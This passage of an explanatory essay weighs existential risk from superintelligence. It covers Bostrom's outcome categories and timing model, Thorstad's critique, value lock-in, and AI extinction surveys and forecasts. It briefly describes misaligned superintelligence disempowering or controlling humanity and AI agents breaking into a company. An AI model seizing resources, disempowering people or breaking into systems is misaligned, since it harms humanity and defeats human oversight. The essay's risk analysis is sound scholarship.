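- In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and rebuilds over and over again.
- On a plateau, technology stops advancing for good, either near today's level or somewhat above it.
- In posthumanity, technology or wealth grows until it radically changes the human condition, for example by letting people live for many centuries.

Posthumanity doesn't require anyone to alter human biology, and it could come through slow growth or a sudden leap. Superintelligence is therefore only one way to reach it.

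Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse could last. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilisation, whatever precautions people took, yet never strong enough to kill everyone. In each cycle, humanity might also escape the pattern or die out. If the combined chance of those two outcomes were 5% per cycle, the pattern would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a hundred cycles. A plateau might last longer, but he thinks it also becomes less likely the further ahead one looks.

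Bostrom's 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* is the text closest to Urban's beam. He called the human condition a "metastable region", which humanity may move around in for a long time but will probably leave in the end. It can leave downwards, into extinction, or upwards, into a technological maturity from which its descendants spread across the reachable universe.

Urban simplified this in three ways. First, Bostrom argues that humanity is more likely to have left the region the longer one waits, which doesn't imply that a superintelligence would push it out at once. Second, the upper exit need not be good. In the talk, Bostrom says that a civilisation could gain access to all those resources and waste them because its values had become corrupted, and he counts that as an existential catastrophe. Third, he allowed in 2009 that a posthuman civilisation might fall back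 into the human condition, though the yearly chance of this might decline, so extinction is the only one of the four outcomes that is impossible to leave.

### The arithmetic of surviving for ever

The formula that gave humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years of natural risk also works for the future. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, the chance of survival falls to half after about 69,000 years and keeps falling towards zero. The same happens at any constant risk, however small, so extinction is certain in the end.

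A falling risk may not be enough either. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and halves every century, so that it runs 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. Or suppose it is 10% divided by the number of the century, which gives 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The two series look alike at first, but they end very differently:

| Risk per century | Survival after 10 centuries | After 1,000 centuries | After a million centuries | For ever |
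|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 99% | 37% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the century's number | 74% | 47% | 24% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The halving risks never add up to more than 20%, while the sum of the other series grows without limit. Provided that no single century is certain to be fatal, humanity has some chance of surviving for ever only if the risks of all future centuries have a finite sum.

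Safety can count as permanent without lasting forever. If the risk of extinction settled at one in a million per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 69 million years, and most people would call that permanent. But unlike extinction, which persists without any effort, this safety would last only while something kept the risk down.

### Whether the dangerous period would end

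In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom gives three reasons why the risk might fall that far. A civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence could rely on the superintelligence's foresight and planning. People might settle other planets. And after a few centuries they might have developed most of the possible revolutionary technologies, so any that were going to destroy them would already have done so.

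The argument from other planets works well for some dangers. If ten settlements each had a 10% chance of dying out in a given century, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing them all in that century would be one in ten billion, and founding more settlements would reduce it further. But a hostile superintelligence could follow people from planet to planet, so the settlements' fates would not be independent.

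Philosophers call the idea that risk is high now but will soon be very low the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. Thorstad disputes it in *High risk, low reward*, where his target is the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable. He begins with a world in which every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk, *r*. The expected value of its future is

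*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, its future is worth only as much as four centuries, because humanity is unlikely to last much longer. The future would be worth 999 centuries if the risk were 0.1%. Making one century safer therefore gains little if all the later ones are just as dangerous.

Thorstad then supposes that the 20% risk lasts for a limited time. He works out the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of human life:

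| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving fifty.

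Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall in risk. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Ord hopes humanity will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to guard against extinction as those countries have now. That would be a big improvement, but far smaller than the hypothesis requires.

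Thorstad gives more weight to Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that people should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety as they become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while most people who worry about extinction blame technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money in the best way, but each country would rather let the others pay to protect the world.

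Thorstad's objections are good ones against the arguments he considers, but Urban relies on a different argument. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, also points out that the danger from asteroids or nuclear war accumulates for as long as people are exposed to it, while superintelligence is a "transition risk" that people might face once and then leave behind. Some danger could remain, however, unless a benign system gained a permanent advantage.

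Uncertainty about the future risk also helps Thorstad's critics, because even a modest chance that the risk will fall can account for nearly all of humanity's chance of a long future. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 10% per century and a 10% chance that it will soon fall almost to zero. Humanity then has about a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years. Applying the average risk of 9% to every century would instead give a chance of about 1 in 12,500.

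None of this is evidence that the danger will pass. If humanity survived the arrival of superintelligence, it would still face engineered diseases, wars and inventions that nobody has thought of. To keep the total risk finite, something with enormous power would have to prevent all of them indefinitely. People might survive under that power without being glad to live under it.

### Lasting outcomes on neither side

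People might live on without any power. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom says that a misaligned system would not necessarily kill everyone. It might leave people a small share of the Earth, much as people set aside nature reserves, because doing so would use few of its resources. It could also protect them from asteroids and epidemics better than they could protect themselves. Humanity would then have landed on the safe side of Urban's beam, but by Greaves's standard it may have suffered an existential catastrophe, because it would have lost most of the value its future could have had.

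A small group in control of an obedient superintelligence could produce a similar result. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that a plateau might last if a very stable political system, supported by surveillance and control of the population, chose to preserve the status quo. Such a regime would have a strong reason to prevent human extinction, since its rulers would die too, so its subjects could be safe from extinction while remaining oppressed.

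There might also be several superintelligences with different owners or goals. They could hold one another in check, as nuclear states have done, and people might gain some bargaining power by being useful to more than one of them. They could also fight, and people might die as bystanders. If the risk of a breakdown stays constant, the balance will eventually fail, whether one system defeats the rest or they all destroy one another. It would last only if the rivals could keep making it more secure, perhaps by jointly building a system to enforce it, which would put one system in charge again.

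### How people could lock in values

No government has lasted forever. Rulers die and their successors want different things, soldiers refuse orders, and foreign enemies invade. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes. A ruler could leave power to a machine that permanently kept the same aims. Machines that did the work of soldiers and police would not have to be persuaded to obey, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. "AGI and Lock-In", a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for millions of years or longer.

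The main reason is that digital information can be copied and checked. Suppose a government stores its founding aims in eleven places, and each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year, machines compare the copies and restore any that disagree with the majority. The aims are lost only if at least six copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is less than one in two billion. Human institutions can't match this, because each generation of officials learns its values afresh and changes them a little.

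The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but one mistake in the software that compares them could ruin them all. Copying also preserves the wording of a goal better than it preserves how the goal is applied. Judges still disagree about how eighteenth-century constitutions apply to inventions that didn't exist when they were written, and a machine with a perfect copy of its instructions would have the same difficulty with new situations. It could consult a stored copy of an AI that its founders had trusted, but that copy might have no good answer for a world so different from its own.

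Values could be locked in without a tyrant. A frightened government might make emergency rules permanent after a disaster, or a company might build its own moral views into a system that later became too powerful to change. Even people with good intentions would have reason to hesitate before locking in their values. If Europeans had been able to fix their values permanently in 1700, slavery might still be legal.

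If certain weapons could always end civilisation, permanent safety would require some institution to enforce a ban on them for ever, which is already a form of lock-in. People might try to fix only a few protections and leave everything else open to change. But they would have to choose those protections correctly the first time, and the institution enforcing them would have to be strong enough to resist everyone who wanted to remove them.

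### If nobody ever builds it

Humanity would also reach neither extinction nor permanent safety if it never built a superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that this could last. His reason is the Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He admits that the conjecture could be false, since some technologies might stay out of reach however long people tried.

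Progress might stop because advanced systems become too complicated to build. Bostrom answers that needing a long series of manageable steps would slow progress without stopping it. Complexity would cause a permanent plateau only if trial and error could not overcome it and it blocked biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.

People might instead refuse to continue, but the refusal would have to hold everywhere for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that enforcing it, for example with worldwide surveillance or technology that changed what people want, might alter human life so much that it counted as posthuman anyway.

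He has since described how a refusal could last without anyone choosing to make it permanent. A swimmer who means to get into cold water can keep deciding to wait another minute. Similarly, the people in charge of launching a superintelligence might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, after which a new group would have its own reasons to delay. Competition would probably prevent this unless one government or international body controlled the decision.

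The view that only extinction and permanent safety can last is reasonable over a million years, because a plateau would have to survive so many chances to end. It is much weaker over a few centuries, because a ban, a balance between rivals or a tyranny could easily last that long. Urban's claim about the tripwire concerns this shorter period.

### What waiting costs

The beam comparison also leaves out the people who will die during the wait, even if humanity survives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, Bostrom (2026) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

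His first model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical promise. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

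That model allows only a choice between launching now and never launching. In the second, people can wait while researchers make the system safer, but 2.5% of them die each year in the meantime. The delay that gives the highest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe at the start and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are *m*₀ and *m*₁, or 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best. It produces delays like these:

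| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

In the model, long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety work is neither very slow nor very fast. If the work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait achieves nearly as much as a long one. Even the optimal delay can leave a large risk. In the case with the 9.4-year delay, the launch still has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

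Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The best delay usually grows if people care less about distant years, but it shrinks if life after the launch would be much better. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2026) likewise takes the paper to mean that slowing down might make sense at the very end but is risky.

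Part of the risk comes from the pause itself. A ban with an exception for national security could move the work into military laboratories, and a strictly enforced ban could lead towards totalitarian government or never end. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to counting only the living

The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. That leaves out all later generations, which Parfit thought were most of what humanity would lose by dying out. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if those generations count, even a very long delay could be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

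The best time to launch depends heavily on whom we count. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from AI against humanity's other extinction risks instead of against individual deaths. In that model, people should launch when another year of safety work would raise humanity's chance of survival by the same proportion as another year of exposure to other dangers would lower it. If those other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is below 1%. Bostrom's formula gives 8 months for the same starting risk and rate of progress.

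Binder still found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish decision-makers who valued their own survival to accept a higher risk. Bostrom's paper has a similar implication, since people who are old or ill gain most from an early launch and have least to lose. If such people led a company, they could serve their own interests by launching early and risking everyone else's lives.

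In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had planned a second analysis aimed at reducing existential risk, but set it aside because the text was already long. When readers on LessWrong objected to the paper, he answered that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, though he thought it could be part of a better one. This is a fair defence of the paper as an exercise, but it means nobody should read the 97% as a risk worth taking.

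Many existing people care not only about how long they live, but also about their children outliving them and the world continuing. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. His reply doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which has no counterpart favouring haste.

Average life expectancy is also a poor guide because it can rise even if most people die. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can be read as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity would be narrowly worthwhile under his first model if the rest lived for 1,400 years. He later partly corrects for this by giving extra years less weight the longer a life already is, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

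The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects on his own behalf as well as that of future generations, because he is 58 and thinks the race to build superintelligence threatens his chance of reaching 65.

The models also share the main weakness of Urban's beam, because they allow only two results, in which either everyone dies or everyone gains a long and healthy life. A tyranny that cured ageing and gave its subjects a life expectancy of 1,400 years would count as a success. Bostrom lets the quality of life differ before and after the launch, but he requires both values to be positive, so his formula cannot represent a long life that is worse than death.

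## How likely each event is, and how far the estimates can be compared

Bostrom's timing formulas require an estimate of the chance that superintelligence will kill everyone. Informed people have put that chance anywhere from about one in a million to near certainty. They disagree far less about the risk from asteroids, because astronomers can count asteroids.

### Counting, extrapolating and judging

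An asteroid more than 1 kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 640,000 years, an average chance of 1 in 6,400 per century. The chance for the coming century is much lower, because astronomers know the paths of about 95% of these asteroids. If only the other 5% pose a risk, the chance is a twentieth of the average, or 1 in 128,000. Toby Ord's published figure, which ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes, is 1 in 120,000. People who do this calculation separately should get nearly the same answer, though they may still disagree about whether anyone would survive the impact.

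The record of past pandemics is patchy and contains no human extinction. Most outbreaks kill few people and a handful kill millions, so an estimate of the extinction risk depends on how quickly the chance falls as the death toll rises. One common assumption is a power law, in which a toll *k* times larger is *k*^*a* times less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a pandemic kills at least 1% of humanity once a century. A pandemic that killed everyone would have a toll 100 times larger. It would happen about once in 10 centuries if *a* is 0.5, once in 100 centuries if *a* is 1, and once in 1,000 centuries if *a* is 1.5.

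A short record can't reliably tell these curves apart, and none of them has to hold all the way to extinction. Immunity and isolation should make the chance fall faster for natural diseases, while an engineered pathogen might not follow any of the curves. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called extinction from a bioweapon extremely unlikely, but Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 1 in 30 this century. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that David Thorstad has criticised that figure as too high.

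There is no record of past superintelligence, so every estimate of its likelihood is a judgement about arguments. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that researchers in this position have to "fumble in the dark". Such a judgement can still be reasonable, but nobody can check it against how often the event has happened before.

### Recurring risks and one-time risks

An asteroid could strike in any century, and surviving this century does nothing to make the next one safer. The arrival of superintelligence would probably happen only once. Its danger therefore has two parts:

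chance of catastrophe = chance that the event happens × chance that it then goes badly

If superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 20% chance of then causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 10%, which is Ord's estimate for AI.

The same formula works for asteroids. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets at one in a million this century. If all of that came from asteroids over 1 kilometre, and such an impact has a 1 in 120,000 chance of happening, then the chance that the impact would be an existential catastrophe is

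(1 / 1,000,000) ÷ (1 / 120,000) = 12%

Ord's figures are too rough for the 12% to mean much by itself, but it suggests that a large impact and the arrival of superintelligence would be about equally dangerous if they happened. Nearly all of the difference between one in a million and one in ten comes from how likely each event is to happen.

A one-time risk can also be expressed as the length of exposure to a recurring risk that gives the same probability. At one in a million per century, the chance of an asteroid catastrophe would reach 10% after about 10.5 million years. For natural pandemics, at Ord's 1 in 10,000 per century, it would take about 105,000 years.

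Confusing a recurring risk with a one-time risk can produce large errors. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A 10% risk that recurred every decade would come to about 65% over a century, but if most of the danger lies in a single transition, the figure for the century could be little more than 10%.

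### The estimates side by side

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk at 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, 2020). His total for all natural causes was 1 in 10,000 (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020). In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he repeated the pandemic and AI figures and said that none of his estimates had moved far. He thought the danger from climate change had fallen and the danger from nuclear war had risen, both from 1 in 1,000. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

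Some of the largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. Its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the next one in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, held a tournament on existential risk in 2022 and now surveys a standing panel of experts. Its newest results on catastrophe are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

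| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from asteroids or comets within 100 years | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | The same, from natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Toby Ord | 2020, little changed in 2024 | The same, from engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Toby Ord | 2020, little changed in 2024 | The same, from misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
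| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | The same | Median 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment caused by AI, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Panel of AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

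The AI figures from 2020 to 2023 are now out of date. Ord wrote his book, and the tournament ended, before the release of ChatGPT. Even the December 2024 survey was more than 18 months old when it was published, and its respondents had not seen AI agents break into another company.

The outcomes also differ too much for the table to show a trend. Some questions cover only extinction, others include permanent disempowerment, and the 2026 panel's question includes disasters from which humanity could recover. None covers threshold events in general, which can be good as well as bad. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will permanently transform humanity's future, and sees a 90% chance that this goes well, would answer 10% to most of the questions.

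*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. That is a much lower bar than Ord's, so the figure is hardly comparable with his 10%.

### What moves the survey answers

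The median answer of AI researchers doubled between the last two surveys, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a fairly small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. In both surveys the mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

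Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, ÓhÉigeartaigh reports, the share of respondents who gave a chance of at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across different wordings. Wording has a much larger effect on questions about timing. In the later survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that machines could automate every occupation only by 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes a similar gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 results. Since researchers' answers to similar questions about their own field can differ by half a century, their estimates of extinction should be given wide margins of error.

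The answer also depends on who responds. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to its later survey, and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than they used to. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust its method is. A low response rate does not prove bias. People with strong views on the danger may be keener to answer, but so may AI enthusiasts.

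Smaller groups are even less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% to a similar question, asked of people at a Harvard event on the subject before it began. A February 2026 survey of 59 people at a summit on existential security found a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In a series of interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about half. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers of the series admit their sample isn't representative, because they found interviewees through their own contacts.

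### Why the tournament's two sides did not converge

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It had four stages of forecasting and discussion, and it rewarded participants for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. The organisers hoped the two groups would learn from each other, because each had a good but different basis for predicting the future.

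*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The relative gap was wider for extinction caused by AI, where the AI experts' median of 3% was about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Individual answers differed far more than the medians. Excluding seven answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%.

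Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. They think this is easier to explain if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades, than if everyone weighs the evidence impartially.

Another possible explanation comes from a smaller project in 2023, in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or an extreme collapse, such as a population below one million for a million years. But when the institute asked about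 the next thousand years, and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%.

Much of the disagreement, then, was about how soon AI might do enormous harm and how extreme the harm would be. The 2026 panel fits this explanation. Its superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and its experts gave 62%. People can agree that AI will probably cause a disaster and still give probabilities of human extinction that differ a hundredfold.

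### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared them with the predictions. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

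This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectation of slow progress. Some of their forecasts on open questions depend on the same expectation. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. But the results don't show that the experts were right about extinction, because someone could have expected a machine to win a gold medal and still have thought it would be easy to control.

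The forecasters were too optimistic on questions outside AI. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected far more machinery for removing carbon dioxide from the air than existed. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The typical forecaster did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, but the median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than most individual forecasters.

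The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. But the most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk than the least accurate quarter. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, which may help, but for now the tournament gives no good reason to prefer either estimate, 3% or 0.38%, over the other.

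The 2026 panel addressed speed more directly by asking experts to imagine different rates of progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The experts' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher in the rapid scenario. The speed of progress accounts for much of the disagreement, but a 10% chance in the rapid scenario is still a judgement with no precedent to base it on.

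### Which past events count as similar

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict. Someone planning a kitchen renovation should probably ask how long other people's took before studying the details of their own. In 2023 the researcher Zach Freitas-Groff tried this for superhuman AGI. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several classes and worked out how often each produced extinction or some other serious failure:

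| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A far more intelligent species appears | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| New products, such as cars and drugs | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
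| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

He combined these in different ways and got chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The averages for the classes differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so the choice of class largely decides the answer. Someone who sees AGI as another hazard like asteroids will get a tiny number, while someone who sees it as the successor to *Homo sapiens* will get a large one.

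Even within one class, the result depends on how one counts. No invention has caused human extinction, but that doesn't make the chance zero. Freitas-Groff therefore used a standard statistical starting point that works as if one had already seen half an extinction and half a safe invention. After *n* safe inventions, the estimate is

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

His lowest result corresponds to about 80 separate inventions and his highest to about seven broad categories of them. Grouping the same history differently therefore changes the answer tenfold. If he had started with one imaginary extinction and one imaginary safe invention, both results would have roughly doubled.

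Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's example with one of its own. Freitas-Groff partly agrees, but argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that people can see which comparison they need to reach a high or low figure. He offers his numbers as a starting point and encourages people to adjust them.

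That is a sensible use of reference classes, but it means they can't replace the arguments about what a superintelligence would do. Asteroids have no goals and humans do, so anyone who decides which of the two a superintelligence resembles more has already taken a position on the most disputed part of the argument. The comparison with species also has the weakness Carlsmith found in the gorilla problem, which is that no other animal designed humans.

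He estimated that AGI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources, with averages of 16% to 26%. These figures are far higher than those for extinction, and he thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe should lie somewhere between the two. The figures on control may matter more for whether superintelligence would be a threshold event, since machines could permanently change humanity's future without killing anyone.

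### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and that 10% did not seem unreasonable. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes both remarks from the same interview. If nobody knows how to estimate the chance, it is fair to ask what the 10% adds. Because a number looks like a measurement, people who repeat it forget that it began as a guess.

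Ord anticipated this objection. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that his figures should show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". The post adds that readers may still anchor on his figures, starting from them and adjusting too little.

Ord, Hubinger, Hinton and Nanda have all put existential risk from AI at or around 10%, as has the median AI researcher, and Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. This agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached their figures separately, but most of them have read or heard one another, which may have drawn their estimates together. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question as the researchers and reports a similar answer. Because such models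 learn from what people write, their answers probably reflect the human estimates and shouldn't count as further evidence.

The best reply to the objection is that describing the odds in words is worse. "Extremely unlikely but not impossible" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, so two people could agree on the phrase without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of a million. Numbers also let people find out that they were wrong, as the tournament's forecasters did about the Olympiad. And a government still has to decide how much to spend on a danger even if it declines to estimate the odds, and if it spends nothing, it has in effect treated the danger as negligible.

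The objection does hold against any single figure quoted without its definition or range, and against fine comparisons. The difference between Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and his 1 in 10 for AI is too small for a government to decide from it which to work on first. A comparison between one in a million and one in ten is still useful, because a guess can be very bad and still leave most of that gap in place.

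### Whether extinction stories crowd out climate change

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that superintelligence is possible and would be terrible if it turned on people, but argue that it attracts too much concern because it makes a good story. They liken Skynet, the machine that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, to the Siberian tiger, and climate change to the sandy blind mole-rat. Both animals are endangered, but the tiger attracts far more concern.

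They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If the pool doesn't grow, more worry about machines leaves less for the climate. They then distinguish changes in worry caused by new evidence from those with other causes, such as a gripping film. They conjecture that ChatGPT justified a little more worry about superintelligence, but that some of the increase came from Hollywood films.

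Films plausibly influence which dangers people think about. But Agar and Vilaça explicitly offer no estimate of how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't say how much worry would be right. They accept that a film about climate change could usefully raise concern that was too low, even without giving anyone new evidence. By the same reasoning, *Terminator* might have done this for AI. If Ord's figures are even roughly right, AI carries a hundred times the existential risk of climate change, and too little of people's worry may go to AI. Someone who rejects his figures, or who cares more about the harm climate change is already doing, could conclude the opposite.

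The surveys also give little sign that fear of a Skynet-like AI dominates people's worries. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 83% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The American public put extinction risk sixth out of eight issues in Coleman and colleagues' survey. None of these results shows whether people worry less about the climate when they worry more about AI, as the argument requires. Weber's limited pool of worry may also matter less for a society than for one person, since different people can work on different problems, as Agar and Vilaça point out.

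Agar and Vilaça reassured readers that a machine like Skynet would be a radical departure from the language models of the time, which mainly wrote text. That is less reassuring now, because sixteen months later agents built on language models broke into Hugging Face. Those agents were nothing like Skynet, but by Agar and Vilaça's own test the attack was new evidence, and so a legitimate reason for more worry.

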